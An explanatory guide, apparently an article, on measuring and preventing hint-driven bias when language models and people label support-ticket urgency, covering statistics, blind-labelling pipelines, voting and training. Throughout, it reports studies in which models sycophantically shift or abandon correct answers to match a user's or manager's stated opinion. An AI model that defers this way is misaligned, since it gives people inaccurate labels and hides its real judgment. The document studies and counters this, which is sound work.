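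The hint has raised the chance of "urgent" by 10 points without increasing the expected number of disagreements. Its effect appears only in the direction of the changes, with 30% of pairs going from "not urgent" to "urgent" and 20% going the other way. Subtracting the floor worked for the 270 messages because both counts started from the same labels and included only changes in one direction.

McNemar's test uses that direction. It ignores the messages whose result stays the same and asks whether the others split more unevenly than chance would explain. If *b* labels go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, the formula, as given in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), is

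χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (27 − 8)² / (27 + 8) = 361 / 35 ≈ 10.3

If the hint had no effect on accuracy, a value this large would occur about once in a thousand tests. An exact version of the test, which is safer when few labels change, gives about two in a thousand. *FIGS* (2026) uses the exact test to compare prompts and explains that random variation between runs doesn't invalidate the test, because noise produces changes in both directions.

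This tests whether accuracy changed, not whether the labels followed the hint. For "I suspect this is not urgent", 10 flips were harmful and 12 were helpful, which gives a χ² of only 0.2. But all 22 flips went towards the manager's label, and the same test applied to their direction gives a χ² of 22. The company should test both accuracy and direction.

### Has the model become worse at judging, or just readier to say "urgent"?

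Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a labeller's errors might change. It assumes the labeller forms an impression of how urgent each message is and answers "urgent" when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of urgent and other messages, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a positive value means the labeller is reluctant to say "urgent".

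The distinction matters because models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many that didn't need it.

Both quantities come from the hit rate (the share of urgent messages found) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other messages labelled urgent):

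d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. With the neutral prompt, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%:

d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

c = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

When the manager suspects urgency, the hit rate is 88% and the false-alarm rate is 19%, which gives a sensitivity of 2.05 and a criterion of −0.15. When the manager suspects the message is not urgent, sensitivity is 2.08 and the criterion rises to 0.52. The model therefore distinguishes urgent messages from others almost as well as before, and the hints mainly move its threshold.

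The small drop from 2.12 to 2.05 may mean nothing, since each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.2. The formulas also assume that impressions of urgent messages are no more spread out than impressions of the others. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found this assumption to be false for three models answering factual questions. Its measure of relative spread, which equals 1 when the two spreads are the same, was well below 1 for every model. A value of 0.83 would be enough for a change of threshold alone to produce the drop in the company's test.

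The same numbers show how much weight the model gives the manager's suspicion. The model labels a message urgent when its text is at least e^(d′c) times as likely in an urgent message as in a non-urgent one. This threshold is 1.6 with the neutral prompt and 0.74 with the hint, so the model behaves as though the suspicion had roughly doubled the odds of urgency. The suspicion's true likelihood ratio is 1, because the test attaches it to every message, urgent or not.

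Models can also overreact to legitimate information of this kind. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told models what share of a set of texts came from an AI and asked them to judge each text. Most of the post-trained models (language models trained further to become assistants) shifted their log-odds by more than the stated share justified.

The criterion moves the same way whether the model believes the manager or becomes more cautious, so the shift alone doesn't show why the model answers "urgent" more readily. For this reason, Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities separately. A preference for one answer word can also look like a threshold. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing their questions so that "no" meant acting, and found that in four of 16 models the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no". The company can run the same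 check by swapping the order of its two labels and by asking about "routine" instead of "urgent".

### What to do with each result

The pattern of results suggests where the company should look next.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The irrelevant note changes labels as much as the hint does | The model reacts to any extra text | Simplify the prompt or try another model, then test again |
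| Labels follow both hints and sensitivity holds | The hint moves the threshold | Label without the hint, and set the threshold openly for every ticket |
| Labels follow both hints and sensitivity falls clearly | The hint displaces evidence in the text | Discard the hinted labels and relabel those tickets |
| Neutral reruns often disagree | The tickets are borderline or the guidelines are vague | Clarify the guidelines before drawing conclusions about hints |

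In the worked case, the company should stop showing managers' suspicions to the model. Showing a suspicion of urgency prevents 8 misses but adds 27 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If the company thinks it is, it should state in the neutral prompt how much worse a miss is.

A small test can miss a real effect. If none of 60 correct labels changes, the harmful flip rate could still be as high as 5%. Gupta and colleagues therefore require an equivalence test or similar evidence before they report that something makes no difference. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. For urgency labels, that limit should be lower for missed emergencies than for false alarms.

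An average can also hide large effects on borderline tickets. Huang and Zhang estimated how close each scenario was to a model's dividing line by asking the neutral question 21 times. The effect of a fairly confident opinion from the user was about 40 points larger on scenarios where the model's answers were split than on those where they were unanimous. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on ten nearly balanced scenarios and 26 points overall. Unanimous scenarios still contributed about half the total effect in the three most easily moved models because they were so common.

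Models or months are hard to compare by flip rate alone. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* points out that a model can flip less often because it was more confident in its first answers, even if the hint influenced it just as much. The paper sorts items into five groups by how much more probable the original answer was than the suggested one, then compares flip rates within each group. A company that can't see its model's probabilities could group tickets by how often repeated neutral runs agree.

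When the reference labels are reliable, the direction of the flips (right to wrong or wrong to right) matters as much as their number, because a single flip rate can't distinguish a model that corrects its mistakes from one that gives up right answers. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem when challenged and gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new work, and when the user stated an opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

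### Checking labels that already exist

Sometimes a rerun isn't possible because the company has retired the model or people assigned the labels. The stored labels can still provide evidence, but each way of using them has a weakness.

The easiest check is to compare labels by requester or by the wording of the request. Suppose 45% of tickets are labelled "urgent" when the manager voiced a suspicion and 20% when the manager didn't. Most of the gap may be legitimate, since managers voice suspicions about tickets that look urgent. Comparing tickets about the same fault helps a little. Automated alerts are better, because the same text can reach the queue many times through different managers. If identical alerts get different labels depending on who forwarded them, their content can't explain the difference.

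Wording can also change labels for reasons unrelated to hints. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave models and crowdworkers reworded instructions for tasks such as rating how offensive a comment was. Changing the set of labels or their format shifted the answers of both groups. Typing errors and a reversed label order affected the people less than the models. So if one support team asks for "urgent or routine" and another for a priority from 1 to 4, their labels can differ even though neither team hints at an answer.

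A company that is still collecting labels can withhold hints at random. Whenever a manager adds a suspicion, a coin toss decides whether the labeller sees it. The two groups of tickets are then alike on average, so any systematic difference in labels comes from the suspicion. Labellers see each ticket only once, so this method works for humans, who might remember a ticket if they had to label it twice. It works as long as they can't see the manager's comment elsewhere on the screen. The method needs more tickets than a paired test. The company would need about 440 tickets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27.5% to 36.25%.

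Randomly withholding the manager's comment measures its total influence, including the effect of any facts the manager learned by phone. To measure the influence of the manager's opinion alone, the company could pass on those facts in every case and randomly withhold only the opinion.

The third option is blind relabelling, in which someone who has seen neither the hint nor the stored label relabels a random sample. The company then checks whether the disagreements lean towards the hints. The sample has to include tickets without hints, to show how often stored and blind labels differ anyway. Suppose the share labelled urgent is 12 points higher in the stored labels than in the blind ones when the manager voiced a suspicion, and 2 points higher when nobody did. The 10-point difference is an estimate of the hint's influence.

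That estimate assumes that the blind labeller lacks the same amount of context in both groups, which is doubtful if managers comment mainly on customers they know. Lucca's inbox owner also had context that the blind annotators lacked. Relabelling only the tickets that look suspicious would not show whether hints were to blame, because errors would be common among them either way.

### How wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

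Companies and researchers often use labels to compare groups, and a modest number of errors can change the result. Suppose two products each have 400 tickets, and a quarter of each product's tickets are urgent. The manager of one product writes "I suspect this is urgent" on every ticket, and the other manager writes nothing. With the error rates above, the model labels 36.25% of the first product's tickets urgent and 27.5% of the second's. This difference is significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.008), although both products have the same share of urgent tickets.

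Ordinary errors usually shrink a real difference. Suppose 35% of one product's tickets and 25% of a second product's are urgent. With the neutral prompt, a model labels 34.5% and 27.5% as urgent, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. If only the second product's manager adds the suspicion to the prompt, the model labels 34.5% and 36.25% as urgent, and the second product wrongly appears to have the larger share of urgent tickets.

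*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often conclusions in social science change when model labels replace human ones. The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published datasets, such as identifying the political leaning of a news article, and had 18 models produce 13 million labels using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels.

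The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference and hypotheses where they didn't. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show one, it disappeared with GPT-4o's labels 32% of the time and reversed 4% of the time. When GPT-4o's labels reproduced the difference in the right direction, the estimate of its size was wrong by 41% on average.

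Even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions, as they did half the time for one task's configuration with an F1 score of 0.93. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold, and agreement among human annotators didn't predict them.

The same flexibility lets a researcher choose a conclusion in advance. By picking from the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could have produced a false positive in 94% of the cases where there was no real difference and reversed 68% of the real differences. The experiment didn't test hints, but a company that tries several prompts and keeps the one whose labels match its expectations lets those expectations influence the results as surely as a hint in the prompt would.

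The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the human labels were themselves a sample. A difference that just reaches significance with one set of labels may just miss it with another. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Baumann and colleagues found that larger models did better, but with diminishing returns.

### Correcting a result with a sample of human labels

The study also tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. Replacing some model labels with human ones did little, and when no real difference existed, at least 30% of tests still found a significant one. Two statistical corrections, Design-based Supervised Learning and Confidence-Driven Inference, use the human labels to estimate the model's errors and adjust the final result. With as few as 100 human labels, Confidence-Driven Inference reduced the false positive rate to the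 intended 5%.

A simpler way to correct the total is to compare the model's labels with a person's blind labels on a random sample. In a large queue where every ticket carries the manager's suspicion, for example, the model labels 36.25% of tickets urgent. A person labels 100 random tickets blind and finds 25 urgent, while the model labelled 36 of the same tickets urgent. Subtracting the 11-point difference from 36.25% gives a corrected estimate of 25.25%. This doesn't identify which tickets are mislabelled, so it helps with a monthly report but not with deciding whom to ring first.

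The correction also adds little precision when the model makes many mistakes. At the error rates in the worked case, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 8.5 points using the 100 human labels alone, so the model's thousands of extra labels add very little.

Baumann and colleagues also found that corrected results missed many more real differences than results from simply mixing human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. Using a random sample of 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. That comparison favours human labels, because the study treated the full set of human labels as the truth. Still, a company that wants to know whether urgent tickets are becoming more common may do better with a few hundred blind labels than with a model's labels for the whole queue.

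### Telling a hint from the model's own definition

Some labels look sycophantic but actually result from the model's own definition of "urgent". If the model labels any broken feature urgent, it will give the export ticket the label the manager expected even without the hint.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied this problem with nine models and five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, their summary for general readers, gives the example of "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech, since it doesn't target a protected group.

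The models first labelled comments knowing only the name of the category. The researchers then added the official definition, labelled examples or both, and these additions corrected only 34.8% of the models' errors. They corrected about 21% of the errors in which a model had been more than 90% confident. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, in which case the prompt shouldn't change the model's answer. But the result suggests that pasting the guidelines into a prompt won't reliably replace the model's existing definition.

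Definitions did have some effect on the models' labels. Given a narrow definition from another collection, such as one limited to attacks on protected groups, the models applied the label 7 to 12 percentage points less often. Broad definitions mostly made them apply it more often. A badly written guideline can therefore shift the share of urgent labels, just as a manager's suspicion does. The models' stated confidence averaged 85% to 91% whichever definition they had, so it didn't reveal these shifts.

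The paired test can separate the effect of a hint from that of a mistaken definition, because a mistaken definition also affects the neutral prompt. In the worked case, the model makes 30 false alarms and 20 misses without a hint. When the manager suspects that the ticket is not urgent, 18 of those false alarms remain, and when the manager suspects that it is urgent, 12 of those misses remain. Together, these 30 errors persist even when the hint points to the right label, so they are the ones to examine for a mistaken definition. The 27 extra false alarms appear only when the manager suspects urgency, so the hint is the better explanation for most of them.

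The company can then ask the model to explain, in its own words, what makes a support message urgent. Casanova and colleagues asked a similar question and measured how closely each answer matched the official definition. Models whose answers matched more closely tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections). If the answer from the company's model mentions broken features but not workarounds, tickets like the export one are likely to be among the model's persistent errors.

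A model can describe a rule correctly and still not apply it, so the company also tests whether the rule changes the labels. It runs the messages through four versions of the prompt, with and without the workaround rule and with and without the manager's suspicion. Suppose the rule cuts false alarms under the neutral prompt from 30 to 10, but the suspicion still adds 27. Then the model had a mistaken definition and also follows hints, and the rule fixed only the definition. If the suspicion adds only 5 once the rule is included, the model probably relied on the manager's suspicion because it didn't know which messages the label covered.

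## How to keep hints out of a labelling pipeline

The surest way to stop a hint from changing a label is to hide it from the labeller, which *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* calls the direct safeguard wherever the workflow allows it. But a manager's note can contain both unsupported suspicion and facts the labeller needs, so the pipeline has to withhold the note without discarding it.

### Separate the item from the request

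The software company can build each labelling prompt from a short list of permitted fields instead of forwarding whatever the manager typed. Before the change, the model receives this:

> I suspect this is urgent, can you confirm? Current priority: 1. "The export button has been grey since this morning. The old export page still works. Please fix it when you can."

After the change, it receives this:

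> Label the message using only the guidelines, the permitted facts and the message.  
> Urgent: a fault stops the customer's work and there is no workaround.  
> Not urgent: the customer can keep working or has a workaround.  
> Unclear: the message doesn't contain enough information to decide.  
> Permitted facts: none.  
> Message: "The export button has been grey since this morning. The old export page still works. Please fix it when you can."  
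> Quote the passage that best supports "urgent" and the passage that best supports "not urgent". If no passage supports a label, write "none" for that label. Then choose one label: urgent, not urgent or unclear.

The manager's suspicion and the ticket's old priority stay in the ticketing system for later use. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide written for older Claude models, has a similar layout. A program inserts only the ticket's text, the prompt defines the categories, and the model returns its reasoning and label separately.

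The separation is easy to test, because the same message forwarded by two different managers should produce identical prompts. A list of permitted fields is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a new field such as "VIP escalation" stays out until somebody decides to include it. Hints can still leak in through an attachment named "urgent_export.png", a queue named "escalations" or earlier conversation history.

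Similar past tickets are a less obvious source of hints, because each one comes with a recorded label. Anthropic suggests retrieving them as examples when requests vary a lot, and reports that this raised accuracy from 71% to 93% in one classification exercise. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on borderline refund and claim requests, each shown with three past cases that were near-copies of the request. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on paraphrases of nine real policies. When the past cases resembled a different request, the effect on DeepSeek was 9 points instead of 43.

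The past cases still influenced DeepSeek after their recorded decisions were deleted. It approved a request 26 percentage points less often when the unlabelled cases beside it deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker by comparison. The company could instead give the model one fixed set of examples with blind labels. These examples might still bias the model's labels, but the bias wouldn't depend on which old tickets the search found.

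Removing a hint from the prompt works better than telling the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave 60 disputes, each told from both sides, to GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B and varied which side was the user's. Both models favoured the user. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which side was the user's reduced this bias but did not eliminate it, and telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other side.

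In a companion test on race and gender, the researchers added a redacted version of the case to the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. This moved GPT-4.1's answers further from those it gave when it had never seen the full case. The average gap in log-odds was 7.3, compared with 3.9 when it saw the full case without that instruction. Starting a new conversation with only the redacted version avoids the problem but requires another call to the model.

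### When the hint is inside the text

Sometimes the hint is part of the item, as when a manager forwards a customer's email with a comment typed at the top. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), Weston and Sukhbaatar proposed a method for such cases in which a model first rewrites the text without the irrelevant or opinionated parts, then answers from the rewritten text alone. According to the summary in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the method beat ordinary prompting on question answering, maths word problems and long-form writing when the input contained opinions or irrelevant information.

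A model asked to rewrite a message without its hint can miss part of the hint. When Christian and Mazor let models write their own redacted prompts, gendered pronouns remained in 18% to 33% of GPT-4.1's prompts and 65% to 78% of Qwen's, depending on the instruction. The model can also delete or soften evidence. Having the model list the sentences to remove and a program delete them is probably safer. The rest of the message then stays unchanged, and a person can check the deletions quickly.

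Some sentences contain both a fact and an opinion. If the manager writes, "They rang to say the old page has stopped working too, so this looks urgent," the rewriter should put the first half under "permitted facts", with its source and time, and delete the second half. The customer's own "URGENT!!!" should stay if the guidelines count it as evidence, which is a decision for the guideline writers rather than the rewriter.

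### Ask a balanced question

Removing the manager's opinion doesn't help much if the question still suggests an answer. Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to test ways of neutralising statements on debatable topics. The estimates below are on the study's statistical scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
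|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The answering model first turns the statement into a question | 0.16 |
| A separate model does so and passes on only the question | −0.55 |

The separate rewriter probably did best because the answering model never saw the original statement. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only a little, so attributing the suspicion to "a manager" wouldn't be enough. The effect may be larger or smaller in labelling, because the topics tested had no clear right answers and language models graded the replies.

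A labelling team always asks the same question, so it can use a fixed choice between labels and doesn't need a rewriter. The fixed choice also avoids the yes/no format that shifted answers in Braun's experiment. Randomising the order of the labels stops a preference for the first option from favouring one label, though it adds some noise.

The "unclear" option gives the model an alternative to guessing when the message has too little information to label. But a labeller can overuse it, much as the strict judges in *Faithful or Fabricated?* declared most pairs a tie whatever labels they saw. The company should compare how often the model answers "unclear" with how often careful people do.

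Asking for a passage on each side makes it harder to overlook the working old page. A similar prompt in *SWAY* (2026) has the model consider both a user's assumption and its opposite before answering. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero, and the models still responded to factual evidence, but Claude Haiku overcorrected and leaned against the user on some questions. A program can check that each quotation appears in the message, but not that the model gave the right one more weight, so tickets with strong passages on both sides are good candidates for human review.

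### Label blind, then reveal the hint

Forensic scientists have a similar problem, because relevant information about a suspect can still bias the person examining the evidence. *Biased and Biasing* describes linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners study the evidence before they see information about the suspect. The FBI moved towards this approach after it wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield. An expanded version, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, orders the remaining information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

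For a support ticket, the first pass uses the blind prompt, and the software stores the resulting label where nobody can overwrite it. In the second pass, a labeller sees checkable facts, such as a system log, then the manager's account of a phone call, and finally the manager's suspicion. The labeller can still use what the manager knows, and the company can compare the two labels to see how much the hint changed the answer.

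The first label should be protected from later revision because models readily change their answers. In a test in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, five small models compared two summaries with false source labels and were then shown the true ones. With a plain prompt, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. When the judge first had to write notes with quotations and could not revise those notes, 5% to 22% changed. The drop is encouraging, but the first verdicts weren't blind, since the models had seen the false labels, and a judge that nearly always declares a tie will look stable for that reason alone.

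A model that has seen the hint also shouldn't choose which label to record. Christian and Mazor showed models the answer given by a blind copy of themselves and let them make the final decision. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

The second prompt should state that nobody has verified the hint. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had judges check whether cited documents were still in force, using a record of replacements that was missing some entries. The judges caught fewer outdated citations with this record than from the texts alone. A label warning that the record was unverified or incomplete largely reversed this drop for three of the four judges, but it also brought back most of the false alarms they had made from the texts alone.

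### When to accept a changed label

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer under pressure that adds no information from correcting a wrong answer after receiving evidence. A rule for accepting changes should block the first and allow the second. For the export ticket, it could work like this:

| Manager's note | Change the label? |
|---|---|
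| "I still think this is urgent" | No, because it contains no new fact |
| "Their payroll runs tonight" | No, because they can still export from the old page |
| "They rang at 11:20 and the old page has stopped working too" | Yes, once someone confirms it, because there is no longer a workaround |

Changing a label should therefore require a fact that the first labeller didn't have, a source that someone can check, and a guideline under which the fact changes the label. A change should also be allowed when the second labeller finds a decisive sentence that the first one missed, since Brown and colleagues found that some notes led judges to make useful new checks. But a labeller biased towards agreeing can usually find something true to quote, so a person should decide these cases, preferably after labelling the message without seeing either label.

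When the manager supplies a new fact, the company can show it to the model without any opinion. It adds the confirmed fact to the "permitted facts" line and reruns the blind prompt in a new conversation. If repeated runs consistently give a different label than before the fact was added, the fact has a clear effect that doesn't depend on the manager's suspicion.

Sending only disagreements to a reviewer keeps the extra work modest, but it can bias the totals even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. In the earlier 400-message example, the neutral prompt missed 20 of the 100 urgent messages and produced 30 false alarms. If the manager suspects every message is urgent, the reviewer sees only the 290 messages that the model labelled "not urgent", and so corrects the 20 misses but none of the 30 false alarms. Accuracy rises from 87.5% to 92.5%, but the share labelled urgent rises from 27.5%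 to 32.5%, further from the true 25%. Also reviewing a random sample of the agreements makes it possible to estimate and correct this bias.

### Warnings, several models and votes

A warning is easy to add and worth trying when the company can't remove a hint. But warnings worked on only some of GPT-4.1's tasks, and Brown and colleagues' one-line guard blocked helpful corrections along with harmful ones. The company would need to check any warning with a paired test.

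Asking several models and taking the majority answer reduces random mistakes, but a shared hint shifts every vote in the same direction. Suppose five models label the export ticket, and each has the same chance of wrongly answering "urgent". The table assumes that their remaining errors are independent, which is the best case for voting.

| Chance that one model answers "urgent" | Chance that most of the five do |
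|---|---|
| 10%, without the hint | 1% |
| 30%, with a mild effect from the hint | 16% |
| 60%, with a strong effect from the hint | 68% |

Voting still helps in the second row, but the result is far worse than without the hint. In the third row, voting makes the mistake more likely, because the answer each model is more likely to give is even more likely to win a majority. Running one model several times has the same limitation. The verdicts that changed in Brown and colleagues' experiment were already majorities of three runs.

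Real models also share errors when there is no hint. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

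effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With a correlation of 0.391, adding more models could not make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent voters (1 / 0.391). On the first dataset, the panel got 72.0% of answers right, and its best member got 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed on the first dataset, they were right 91% of the time, while independent voters with the same error rates would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Established methods, such as weighting votes by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

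Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result: ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families, prompt styles and training seeds did not eliminate shared errors. Unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially when the models were all shown the same suspicion.

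Votes are more useful on the blind prompt, where disagreement helps identify borderline tickets. Five votes cost five times as much as one, so the company might use them only for tickets where a mistake would be expensive.

### Controls for human reviewers

A human reviewer can also label first and see the model's label afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order in a multilingual project with more than 10,000 items, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. The model's labels still revealed some examples that the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which is a clue about the speaker's diet. However, a review limited to disagreements misses any mistake that the person and the model both make.

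The main drawback of hiding the model's labels is that the work can take longer. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* found that it took about 50% longer, although suggestions saved no time in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. A company that can't label every ticket blind could hide the suggestion on a random fifth of them and compare those labels with the rest. The tool has to lock the first label before revealing anything.

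Another control is to plant wrong suggestions and count how many the reviewers accept. This also helps to interpret the share of suggestions that survive review. Suppose 90% of the model's ordinary suggestions survive, and reviewers accept 12 of 40 planted mistakes, or 30%. If reviewers never change a correct suggestion, the model's accuracy *a* satisfies

0.9 = a + 0.3(1 − a)

so about 86% of its suggestions were correct. With only 40 planted mistakes, the acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, which puts the model's accuracy between 82% and 88%.

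The planted mistakes should resemble the model's real ones. Participants in an experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues were much better at spotting an altered digit than a broken rule, so a test with obvious errors would make reviewers look more careful than they are. Planted errors may also do little to make people more alert, since three wrong suggestions at the start had no such effect in that experiment. The company should plant errors only in closed tickets, because a false "not urgent" label on a live ticket could delay the response to a real emergency.

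### Warm-up items

Reviewers can also anchor on the items they have just seen. *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, AAAI 2024) tested whether a few well-chosen warm-up items reduce this effect. Across 17 experiments, 1,640 people rated customer reviews from 1 to 5 for how positive they were. People who began with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with very negative ones gave higher scores.

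The researchers used earlier results to work out which opening reviews were followed by accurate ratings. Their rules were to start with a review that isn't extreme, follow it with a very negative one and finish with one close to the middle of the scale. People should also largely agree about the second and third reviews. The statistical model behind these rules was only 61% accurate, so the experiments that tested the rules are better evidence.

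| Reviews rated after the warm-up | No warm-up | Three random reviews | Three chosen reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, first set | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Food, second set | 0.44 | not tested | 0.34 |
| Hotels | 0.21 | not tested | 0.16 |

The numbers are average errors against the average rating from more than 100 other people. They seem to exclude the unavoidable error that comes from using whole numbers when the average might be 3.4. For the first food set, that unavoidable error is 0.19, so the total error would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.66, or by about 14% instead of the reported 19%. The rules came from food reviews, so the improvement on hotels suggests they aren't specific to one subject.

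Each person rated only 15 reviews after the warm-up, and much of the benefit came early. In the first five reviews, the error was 0.46 with the chosen warm-up and 0.61 without it. By the end, people without a warm-up had improved to about where the others started. The three warm-up items add 20% to a batch of 15 but only 1% to a batch of 300. However, the average improvement would probably be much smaller in a long batch too.

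A support team could start each shift with a moderately serious ticket, a clear emergency and a borderline ticket with an agreed label. This might stop a run of trivial tickets from making the next one look like a crisis. But Toker and colleagues did not show anyone a suggested label, so there is no reason to expect these warm-up tickets to replace blind labelling. They also removed people who gave the wrong kind of score to two extreme reviews. Such attention checks catch careless labellers, but a careful labeller can pass them and still follow a plausible suggestion.

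### A worked pipeline for urgency labels

The export ticket could go through the company's pipeline as follows:

1. The software saves the manager's request and copies only the customer's message and any confirmed facts into the labelling prompt.
2. The model answers "not urgent" in a new conversation and quotes the sentence about the old page. The software locks this as the text label.
3. The software compares the text label with the manager's suspicion. Because they differ, it sends the ticket to a reviewer. It also sends tickets labelled "unclear" and a random 5% of the rest, so the reviewer can't assume that every ticket in the queue is disputed.
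4. The reviewer labels the message blind, then sees any new facts, and finally sees the manager's suspicion and the model's label. The reviewer can add an updated label only under the rule for accepting changes.
5. A separate escalation rule decides at once whether someone should ring the customer, without waiting for the review.

The escalation rule can use the manager's suspicion because the rule is for choosing an action, not for judging what the text supports. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary call, as assumed earlier, calling is worthwhile when the probability of an emergency is above about 9%.

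Suppose the company follows up on 290 tickets whose text label is "not urgent" and finds that 20 were emergencies. Managers had voiced a suspicion about 12 of those 20 tickets and 54 of the other 270.

| Text label and hint | Tickets | Emergencies | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not urgent, manager suspects urgency | 66 | 12 (18%) | Ring the customer |
| Not urgent, no suspicion | 224 | 8 (4%) | Leave in the normal queue |

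Without the rule, the company misses 20 emergencies, which do as much harm as 200 unnecessary calls. With the rule, it misses 8 emergencies and makes 54 unnecessary calls, which is as harmful as 134 unnecessary calls in total. The follow-up has to establish what happened to the customer, because asking the same managers whether they had been right would count their suspicions twice.

The rule also works when a manager suspects that every ticket is urgent. Only 7% of the 290 tickets were emergencies, so that manager's suspicion wouldn't trigger a call. The company should recalculate these shares for each manager or team when it has enough tickets. It should call by default for "unclear" tickets until it knows how many turn out to be emergencies.

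For the export ticket, the company's record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text label | Not urgent |
| Evidence | "The old export page still works." |
| Manager's view | Suspects urgent, no reason given |
| Updated label | None |
| Action | Ring the customer |

If the customer says on the phone that the old page has now failed too, the company adds the updated label "urgent" and records the new fact and the time of the call. The text label remains "not urgent" because the original message still supports it. An audit of the labeller should use the text label, while a monthly count of emergencies should use the updated one.

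## How to train models to ignore a hinted label

Developers can't keep hints out of prompts that other people write, and even a careful pipeline lets some through, such as a comment typed into a forwarded email. They therefore try to train the model to give the label the text supports even when it sees a hint.

Developers can train the model on invented examples, on its own answers to neutral prompts, or on better preference data. They can also change its activations while it runs, without retraining it. Most of the experiments test only wrong hints, so a model that had learned to contradict the user would score well on them.

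### Invented users with random opinions

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) built training examples from 17 public classification datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topic and offensive language. They turned each text and its label into a true or false claim, for example that "this movie is great" is or is not positive sentiment. An invented professor agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, and the model had to say whether it agreed with the claim. The right reply depended only on the dataset's label. Because the professor was right about half the time, a model that always agreed or always disagreed with the professor would do no better than chance.

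For support tickets, the claim could be that the export message is urgent. A manager agrees with the claim in one copy and disagrees in the other, but the right reply is "disagree" in both.

Before training, Wei and colleagues asked the model about each claim without the opinion and dropped every claim it got wrong. If the model can't tell whether a claim is true, the right reply seems to match the professor's opinion half the time for no reason, so the model may learn to answer at random whenever it sees an opinion. A 62-billion-parameter model became almost perfect on a later test when trained with this filter, but behaved erratically when trained without it.

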